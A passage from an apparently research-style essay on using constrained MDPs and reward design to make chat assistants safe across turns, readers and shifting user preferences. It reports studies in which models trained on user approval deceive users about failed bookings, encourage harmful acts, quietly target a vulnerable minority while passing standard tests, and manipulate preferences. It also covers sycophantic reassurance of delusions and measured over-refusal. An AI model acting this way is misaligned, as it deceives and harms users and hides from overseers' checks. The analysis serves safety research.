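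Chua and colleagues illustrate their framework with two answers to a question about the capital of France. The good answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The bad one is "The capital of France is Berlin. You idiot!" They don't train on this pair, but we can apply the grid's labelling rule to it, counting each word and punctuation mark as a token.

The first five words are the same in both answers and follow the same history, so each is labelled 0 once and 1 once. The cost c that minimises −log(1 − c) − log c is 0.5, so each of these words gets that cost. "Paris" and its full stop get 0, and the five tokens from "Berlin" to the exclamation mark get 1 each. Without discounting, the correct answer has a total cost of 2.5 and the bad one 7.5. A limit of 2 would rule out the correct answer but allow an empty one, which has a cost of 0.

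The 0.5 is a sensible forecast that an answer with this opening will turn out badly, but applying it as a penalty at every word counts the same forecast repeatedly. As with reward shaping, we could instead penalize only changes in the forecast: −0.5 for "Paris", +0.5 for "Berlin" and 0 for the other tokens. That removes the double counting, but the insult then adds no penalty, because the answer was already certain to be bad after "Berlin".

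No way of dividing the cost can show which part of the answer was at fault. The pair is consistent with a rule against falsehoods, a rule against insults, both rules, or even a rule against exclamation marks. Two more examples would help: "The capital of France is Berlin." and "The capital of France is Paris. You idiot!" If raters call both unsafe, falsehood and insult are each enough to make an answer bad.

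For dialogue, Chua and colleagues suggest separate cost functions for toxicity and for consistency with a knowledge base. These could identify both faults in the Berlin answer. But the designer would then have chosen the constraints in advance, and the examples would only help to measure them.

### Harm at the end of a long reply

The experiment uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step. This makes little difference on the grid, where the shortest route takes eight moves and the last move keeps 93% of its weight. In a token-level MDP, the same discount multiplies a cost at token 500 by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. An insult there with a cost of 1 would add only about 0.007 to the total, so a limit of 0.01 would allow one in every reply. An assistant could also lower the discounted cost of harmful advice by putting a long introduction before it.

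The discount also shrinks later rewards, but the limit stays the same, so later harm uses up less of it. Developers can easily avoid this by setting γ to 1 or by discounting once per turn. A per-token discount is especially unsuitable for Safe RLHF, which assigns the whole cost of a reply to its last token, because longer replies would then count as safer.

### Harm that builds up over several turns

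Replies that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose the assistant tells reader B that index funds have usually beaten savings accounts over long periods. Two turns later, it mentions that investors can normally sell their shares within a few days. Both statements are true, but together they persuade B to keep the $20,000 in a fund until the payment is due, which neither would have done alone.

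A cost that depends only on the latest reply can't capture this. Suppose each remark costs 0.5 whatever came before, and the limit on the average cost per user is 0.6. An assistant that makes one of the remarks to every user averages 0.5 and harms nobody. An assistant that makes both remarks to half of its users and neither to the rest also averages 0.5, but it endangers the debtors who hear both.

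If the states are histories, the cost can be 1 for making either remark after the other and 0 otherwise. The average costs are then 0 and 0.5, so a constrained MDP can represent the harm correctly.

A model still doesn't learn this cost from labels for individual steps. If raters judge each remark by itself, they find both harmless and the total cost is zero. If they judge the whole conversation and every step gets the same label, the first remark is labeled 1 even though it was harmless when the assistant made it. Adding an otherwise identical conversation that contains only the first remark lowers that remark's fitted cost to 0.5, which is still too high. Real conversations also rarely match this exactly.

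Chatbot conversations about delusions show why the history matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a simulated exchange in which a user becomes convinced that they are developing a new theory of AI sentience. The language model Qwen 3 32B gradually stops pushing back. When the user mentions that family members are worried, it replies, "You're not losing touch with reality." The same sentence could be kind and accurate if the user had only forgotten an appointment. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, has a judge list each harmful behaviour in the assistant's replies and rate its strength from 1 to 3. The sum of these ratings would be the kind of cost a constrained MDP uses. This cost could capture the harmful reassurance if the judge considers the context, but it would miss harm from a series of replies that each look acceptable.

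*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) measured how much harmful help models give when a simulated user spreads a request over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B's harm score rose from 9.85% when the user stated the whole aim in one message to 86.36% when the user approached it in stages. The score rose from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini. A model that recognises a harmful aim when the user states it openly may therefore still help with the separate steps.

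### Better evidence about what went wrong

One response is to score whole replies or conversations and let the training algorithm divide the score among steps. According to the survey, a network can predict a cost for an entire path without splitting it into a sum. This matches what raters know, and He and colleagues' theorem on whole-reply rewards applies equally to costs. The drawback is noisy credit assignment. *TraCeS* (2025) uses verdicts on whole paths to learn how much each step contributed to a violation, without knowing the true cost or limit. It met the limit on most of its simulated control tasks, but dialogue offers far fewer repeated situations to learn from.

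Guo and colleagues score whole conversations to train a monitor that advises an assistant as it talks with a user. Half of the monitor's reward depends on a classifier's harm score for the finished conversation. The other half rewards silence when the user's aim is harmless and one or two interventions when it isn't. The monitor has no access to the user's aim, but it can prompt the assistant to ask about it. Training tries several interventions from the same point and compares how the conversations end, which helps show which intervention mattered. On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the monitor reduced harm and kept unnecessary refusals low. A language model played the users, so the monitor's effect on real users is uncertain.

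More varied examples can help separate different faults. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) starts from a token-level constrained MDP but uses safe and unsafe labels for whole texts. Its method fits a set of linear limits, called facets, to a language model's internal activations at the last token. A text counts as safe only if its activations stay within every limit. The system was given no categories of harm, but individual facets still specialised. In tests on texts about child abuse, one facet responded strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying. With enough examples of insults without falsehoods and falsehoods without insults, a similar method might separate the two faults in the Berlin answer.

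The method can also adjust the activations while the model writes to bring them back within the limits. On Llama2-7B, this cut the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 12.92% to 0.26%, with almost no change in accuracy on a general knowledge test. On Ministral-8B, the rate fell from 55.77% to 3.25%, but the replies to many attacks were incoherent. The attacks were designed to elicit harmful answers to particular requests, so the results don't show whether the facets would detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

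Developers can also write down a rule, such as "Do not recommend investing money that the user owes soon." This identifies the fault without any examples, and a judge can apply it to the whole conversation history. Examples would still help to decide what "soon" means. But neither the rule nor a label on the transcript will protect a user who never mentions the debt.

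## Harm that depends on who reads the reply

A constrained MDP assigns a cost c(h, y) to reply y after history h. Readers A and B send the same first message, so a plain "yes" to the index fund has the same cost for both, although it does A no harm and leaves B unable to pay a debt. To describe the actual harm, we need a third argument:

k(h, y, u)

Here u stands for the facts about people that affect the harm, such as their debts, illnesses and intentions. The cost c(h, y) can match k exactly if the history contains those facts. Otherwise, no single cost can be right for both readers, however many labels the developer collects.

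### Vulnerable readers, malicious readers and third parties

The missing fact may be the reader's vulnerability, such as Reader B's debt, or an eating disorder in someone who asks how long a person can go without food. Some vulnerable readers would gladly mention the fact if they knew it mattered.

A malicious reader has a reason to hide their intent. Someone who asks which investment scams work best on retired people could be a daughter worried about her parents or a fraudster, and the fraudster will try to write like the daughter.

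The reply can also harm someone outside the conversation. If reader B can't pay, the lender loses money too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) mentions a parent whom ChatGPT advised against screening an exposed infant for tuberculosis. Here u has to describe the infant as well as the parent. The parent may be happy with the reply, so user satisfaction doesn't measure the harm.

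### One reply, two safety scores

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety score changes when the judge knows who is asking. They had GPT-4o use Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone could ask, whatever their circumstances. They put a selection of these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including income and debt.

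OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of every reply twice, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. Without a profile, replies scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both domains. For users of medium vulnerability, health advice lost about a point and financial advice scored about the same. For users of low vulnerability, the generic score was accurate or slightly too low.

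Because users often say something about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile.

They had expected the choice of facts to matter. One set of prompts used the facts that professionals considered most relevant, and another used those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so the results did not differ significantly. Users seem to know what is relevant, at least when a survey shows them the options. The remaining gap could come from the nine facts left out, or from models making poor use of the five they had. It could also come from the judge, which may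 rate almost any advice as risky for a person in serious trouble.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores. They treat the consistent pattern across models and domains as preliminary evidence that o3 is a reliable judge. But o3 scored all the replies, so a bias in its scoring would look just as consistent.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that model judges tend to keep applying a default idea of safety when given a different policy. They gave 13 judges altered safety policies that should have changed over 15% of the verdicts on one dataset, but on average the judges changed only 5%. When the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. This rigidity would make the gap in *Safe for Whom?* look smaller than it really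 is. It is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to use such a judge in training and tells it to treat debtors differently.

### Facts from earlier conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same rubric to real conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full histories, including 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies first on their own and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The table covers the 5,657 conversations with such a profile. A conversation counts as high-risk if any reply in it scored 3 or less.

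| Country | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable were rated high-risk once the judge saw the profile, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became acceptable. The share rated high-risk rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. Fasting and heavy lifting carry little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

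One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile, and found a concrete fault in each. No one did a similar check of the scores with profiles, and no clinician took part. The data don't show whether anyone came to harm. The participants were paid crowdworkers, and the conversations in the table were riskier than average even without profiles.

In most of the harmful cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had already typed the crucial fact, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. Some harm that seems to depend on who reads the reply therefore depends on what the user typed before. If the state included all of a user's conversations, an ordinary cost function could account for these facts, but not for a debt that reader B has never mentioned.

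### Telling the model who is asking

In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on such facts when they have them. They define a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. Their benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 157 user profiles based on medical conditions and criminal records. It includes 1,507 requests that a model should refuse because of the user's profile, such as an order for alcohol from someone who is pregnant. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, and the model should fulfil them.

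The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the harmful requests on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it fulfilled only 69.5% of the harmless ones. Average refusal rates were 42.7% for requests that could assist illegal or unethical acts, 16.7% for risks to mental health and 10.3% for risks to physical health. A two-step prompt, in which the model first lists what to avoid with this user and then replies, raised Claude's score to 83.5%, but raised the average of the 15 general-purpose models only from 21.3% to 28.0%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

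U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe, which is a crude standard. If a person with a conviction for arson asks how to start a fire quickly, the model passes only if it refuses, even though the person may be going camping. This treats the conviction as proof of intent when it is only evidence. A careful answer to someone with depression may also be better than a refusal.

Wu, Sun and colleagues rated safety on a graded scale in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025). Their 14,000 scenarios come with and without a user profile, and adding the profile raised six models' average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. They also built a system, RAISE, that asks for the most useful facts first and stops when it has enough. It asked each user 2.7 questions on average and improved safety scores by up to 31.6%. This supports asking reader B about debts, although the best questions depend on the domain.

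Knowing more about a user can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares assistants with and without memory on the same harmful requests. It identifies a failure called "intent legitimation", in which innocent facts from earlier conversations make a harmful request look legitimate. In one example, the assistant misreads a harmful request because it remembers that the user goes hiking. A malicious user could exploit this by first building up an innocent history.

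### Averaging the harm over possible readers

A defender of the MDP can reply that the history always determines a probability for each kind of reader. The harm can then be averaged like any other hidden fact:

c̄(h, y) = Σᵤ P(u | h) · k(h, y, u)

This is an ordinary cost on histories, and its expected total under any policy equals the true average harm. The argument is correct, and it also covers malicious readers and third parties if u includes them. A constrained MDP can therefore cap average harm even when the reader's identity is unknown.

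But a limit on average harm may not protect reader B. Suppose debtors are 20% of the people who send the savings message, a plain "yes" harms every one of them, and each harm counts as 1. The average harm is then 0.2, so a limit of 0.25 would let the assistant say "yes" to everyone, including every reader B. The rarer such readers are, the less the limit protects them. If they were 1% of users, even a limit of 0.01 would allow the assistant to harm them all.

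*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem with Safe RLHF, "safety compensation", in which safe replies offset harmful ones. In one experiment, a model met its limit on average cost although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe reply to one prompt can't offset a harmful reply to another.

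RePO treats readers A and B the same, because they send the same prompt and the cost model gives "yes" a single score. If that score is above zero, training discourages the answer for both. If it is below zero, perhaps because the raters pictured reader A, reader B gets no protection.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, by comparing it with the distribution under a reference policy. This can catch rare but severe harms that an average hides. But in the savings example every cost is 0 or 1, so the average already determines the distribution. Even with graded costs, the distribution would show how much harm occurs but not who suffers it.

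### A limit for each kind of reader

Instead, the designer can set a separate limit for debtors:

E[total cost | the reader is a debtor] ≤ 0.25

Saying "yes" to everyone now exceeds the limit, because it harms every debtor. Asking about timing first can keep harm within the limit. If 80% of debtors disclose the debt and the assistant says "yes" to everyone else, 20% of debtors are harmed.

A constrained MDP can represent this too, since it allows several costs. The cost for debtors, B, is:

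c_B(h, y) = P(B | h) · k(h, y, B) / P(B)

P(B) is the share of debtors among all users. After the first message, the cost of a "yes" is 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1. After the answer "not soon", the chance that the reader is a debtor is about 4.8%, so the cost is 0.24. Since 84% of users reach that point, the expected total is 0.2, as before.

The assistant therefore doesn't need to know which reader it is talking to, but the developer needs to know how many users are debtors and how many of those debtors stay silent. Transcripts don't show either number, so checking the limit on real users requires finding out who was in debt.

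Harm to each group is easier to measure with simulated users, because the developer wrote their profiles and can count it directly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) likewise relies on data labelled by group. Its method trains a model to reduce the loss of the worst-off group. Focusing only on that group can hurt average performance, so the method also has a setting that blends the group's loss with the average loss.

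The designer also has to choose the groups. Suppose we split the debtors into those who disclose when asked and those who never do. For the silent group, asking makes no difference. To keep their average cost at or below 0.25, the assistant can say a plain "yes" to at most a quarter of the people who answer "not soon". Nearly all of those people are like reader A. As the groups get narrower, the limits approach a rule that every reply must be safe for the most vulnerable person who might read it.

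*WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates how models answer people looking for information, includes a criterion of this kind. For full marks, a reply must be safe for all vulnerable groups, and financial content must not encourage risky behaviour in users who may be unable to absorb losses. "An index fund is a good choice for money you won't need for five years" would probably pass and still be useful to reader A. Other questions allow no such compromise. A direct answer about how long people survive without food may satisfy a curious reader but endanger one with anorexia. The choice of groups and limits, which the mathematics doesn't determine, sets how much one reader gives up to protect the other.

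### Judging what a reply makes possible

The assistant's estimate of who is reading is least reliable when the reader wants to deceive it. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a technical question intends harm, and a detailed answer would let that person do 1,000 units of harm. Answering then does 1 unit of harm on average. If clever wording lowers the assistant's estimate of malicious intent to one in 100,000, the average harm it calculates falls to 0.01 units, although a malicious reader could still do just as much harm with the answer.

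Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in OpenAI's earlier models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. When they asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge, it fully answered a neutral, technical version of the request but refused a version that sounded more sinister, even though both were for the same information.

OpenAI's alternative, safe completions, judges what the reply would make possible instead of guessing what the user intends. For illicit behaviour, the main test is "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to harm. An overview of how car thieves operate can pass, while step-by-step instructions can't. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns:

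reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply can also score well for helpfulness by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged the models' replies about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also did better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, although the two differ in many other ways. Of the unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of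 harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The method still depends partly on intent. If a user states a plan to hurt someone, the policy requires a refusal, even of general information it would otherwise allow. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and tries to make refusals more constructive.

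The reward also lets greater helpfulness make up for lower safety. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.6 earns 0.6, while a perfectly safe reply that is half as helpful earns 0.5. Training therefore favours the borderline violation, which a hard constraint would exclude.

Safe completions work better for dangerous information than for personal advice. The evaluation covered illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and private information, and a plain "yes" to the index fund falls under none of these. The reward model receives only the prompt and the final reply, so it can't take account of reader B's debt unless the prompt mentions it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries in their data. They can't explain the rise, but the safety gains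 that OpenAI measured for GPT-5 evidently did not extend to these conversations.

### The privacy cost of a profile

Protecting people with hidden vulnerabilities usually requires collecting more information about everyone. To find out about reader B's debt, the assistant has to ask reader A about debts too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that a safety check based on profiles requires reading and storing more personal information, and that chat logs already allow sensitive inferences about health. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

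Each of these safeguards limits how well the profile can protect users. If the profile expires, the assistant may forget an illness that still matters, and if users control it, they can delete a debt or a conviction. They may have good reason to, especially if the assistant refuses their requests because of such facts, as U-SafeBench requires. The people who most need advice that fits their circumstances are often those who would be harmed most if someone else saw their profile.

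## Users whose preferences change during the conversation

An assistant's replies may change what a user wants, even though they don't change facts such as the user's debts. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Help me keep my savings out of the stock market, and refuse if I ever ask you to invest them." A month and many conversations later, the user asks it to buy shares. An MDP has one reward function, so its designer has to count the purchase either as what the user wants or as what the user asked the assistant to prevent.

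*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to help her order some. The assistant may itself have caused the change. If training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction, it can get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat well.

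### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic-reward MDP, keeps the states and actions of an ordinary MDP and adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything about the user that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition function covers the user's mind as well as the world:

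P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In Dai and colleagues' tests, the simulated user's intent moved towards a fixed target, whereas here the assistant's actions can determine which θ comes next. Several reward functions can also apply to the same action. For example, D's preferences at the start of the month and at the end both apply to buying shares.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the user could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob.

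| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for showing the theories | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Showing Bob the theories puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural one. No policy suits him in both states, because in the natural state he wants never to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, while in the influenced state he always wants to see them.

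*Real-time reward* scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. If the system shows him the theories at each of H steps, the first step earns −100 and every later one earns 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him the theories is better over three (100 versus 30), and the gap grows with each further step. The optimal policy for any horizon longer than two steps therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

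If we instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences, three steps of influence score −300 and the system leaves him alone. But this works only because Bob starts in the natural state. If he already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep showing them to him. Even if he then lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the theories.

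### Adding the user's mind to the state

Using the history as the state answered several earlier objections to Markov rewards, so it's natural to try adding θ to the state too. This is mathematically possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole sequences of states, actions and cognitive states, an ordinary MDP exists with the same optimal policies. They put the full record in the state and give the whole score as reward at the end, much as we did for finished conversations.

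The designer still has to choose how to score actions. When D asks for shares, buying them gets a single reward, but D values the purchase differently in each of two states of mind. Using the current θ, the obvious choice, is real-time reward, which leads the system to convert Bob.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to do something that the user rejects in every state of mind. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person rates doing nothing at 25 and being influenced at 20. Doing nothing is better at every step under both reward functions, and doing nothing for three steps earns 15. But influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45.

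The two reward functions in this example differ only by a constant of 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons between replies don't reveal such constants. If a developer learns a separate reward function for each cognitive state from comparisons made in that state, the developer can't tell from the data whether moving the user from one state to another is an improvement, and real-time reward depends on an unmeasured constant.

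Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, yet any rule that considers only the states, actions, transitions and rewards must treat them alike. A critic could reply that a fuller model would record that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on missing detail, but doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact in practice. Even with those facts, someone would have to decide how they affect which preference changes are legitimate.

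### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to two examples. Bob starts in his natural state, with a horizon of at least three steps. Derek longs to be a poet and would become one if his AI assistant encouraged him, but he would then dislike it.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Permits unwanted influence |
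| Final reward | The user at the end | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step | Permits almost any influence that wins the user over |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Locks in a bad start, and can make the later user miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Permits some unwanted influence |
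| Myopic reward | The user at that step, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Permits influence that pays at once, and gives up planning |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state, which the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Needs someone to know which state is right |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that step, but the AI may not alter how the user changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly everything |
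| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly everything when the states disagree |

Developers can choose one of these objectives unintentionally through how they collect feedback. Thumbs-up ratings after each reply resemble real-time reward if training maximises their total. A rating from the user at the end of the conversation resembles final reward, which gives the assistant a reason to flatter the user or hide its mistakes before the rating. Learning a user's preferences once and then training on long simulated conversations resembles initial reward.

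ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, keeps only policies that every possible version of the user considers at least as good as inaction. From these, it picks a policy that no other policy can improve on for one version of the user without being worse for another. This allows some influence. If Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, the assistant may encourage either career. But natural Bob vetoes any influence, and Diana's tired self vetoes the nudge.

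The constrained version is even harder to apply to a chatbot. If θ includes beliefs, telling D about a fund's fees changes θ, so the constraint would forbid it unless D was about to learn the same thing anyway. Inaction is also hard to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant doesn't answer, D may ask a friend or another chatbot, and each would influence D differently.

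### What a shorter horizon gives up

With a horizon of one or two steps, a system maximizing real-time reward has no reason to convert Bob, because the later rewards can't make up for the initial loss of 100. A short horizon also prevents the system from learning, during training, any form of influence that takes longer than the episode.

Long horizons, by contrast, can make it optimal to change the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for deterministic problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the user's long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward causes that change.

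But some influence is rewarded immediately. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery can work the same way in dialogue if users enjoy it at first and later stop believing the assistant.

A short horizon also gives up the benefits of training over whole conversations. For example, a tutor would get no credit for spending five turns on an idea that helps the student only in the sixth.

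A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than its designers think. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each video separately, based on its predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Each time the developers retrain the predictor on the system's own recent data, the policy moves closer to the one that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. An assistant that chooses each reply by the predicted chance of the user returning tomorrow could develop in the same way.

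### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations of one or two turns with simulated users. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted support for them. In another setting, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

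In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

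Most of these behaviours exploit what users already want, so they're weaker evidence about changing preferences. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, but its simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity once they tried it, which the researchers call unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with better methods for long conversations.

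Real people may also reward the wrong kind of influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. Participants rated the one promoting the theory as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who used such ratings as a final reward would train the assistant to promote conspiracies. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to take a side and allowed them to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that assistants promote conspiracies unprompted. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused.

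In longer conversations, an assistant can reinforce a false belief without being told to, as Qwen 3 32B did when it stopped challenging a user's theory of AI sentience. Measuring only how far opinions move can miss this, because sycophancy may leave an opinion unchanged. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism with people in the UK, therefore separates the effect of an AI's arguments from the effect of its accommodation of the user. But agreement doesn't always entrench a view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots that tried to weaken people's political views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, while chatbots that tried to strengthen those views had no detectable effect.

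### How far conversations move people

The largest effects come from conversations in which the AI tries to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters on UK policy issues. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI systems moved agreement by about 14 percentage points and the debaters by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

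Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Since chatbots can't force people into such conversations, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared outside them.

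These results are reassuring about mass persuasion, but less so about the incentives in training. An average change of 1 point could mean that everyone changed slightly or that 2% of users changed by 50 points, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to target such a minority. Political opinions may also be firmer than reader C's plans for $20,000, which hardly existed before the assistant asked about a home.

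The timing of the reward matters too. If users rate the assistant at the end of a conversation, it earns full reward even for a change of mind that fades within months, and users may act on it before it fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, more than three times the effect of professional canvassers. Months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the first donation had already gone through. Similarly, someone who buys a fund after a persuasive conversation has already spent the money if the effect later fades.

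### When changing minds is the purpose

Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main benefit of an AI tutor or therapist. A student whose beliefs don't change during a course has learned nothing from it, and a patient may start therapy in order to stop wanting something. Influence is therefore not harmful in itself, and an objective that forbids it would rule out some of the most useful conversations.

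One alternative is to judge how the change comes about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An MDP over histories can represent much of this distinction by penalising false statements and hidden aims, whatever the user ends up believing. A designer could then penalise a system for lying to Bob without first deciding whether his earlier or later preferences are right.

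Some evidence suggests that such rules would help. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues.

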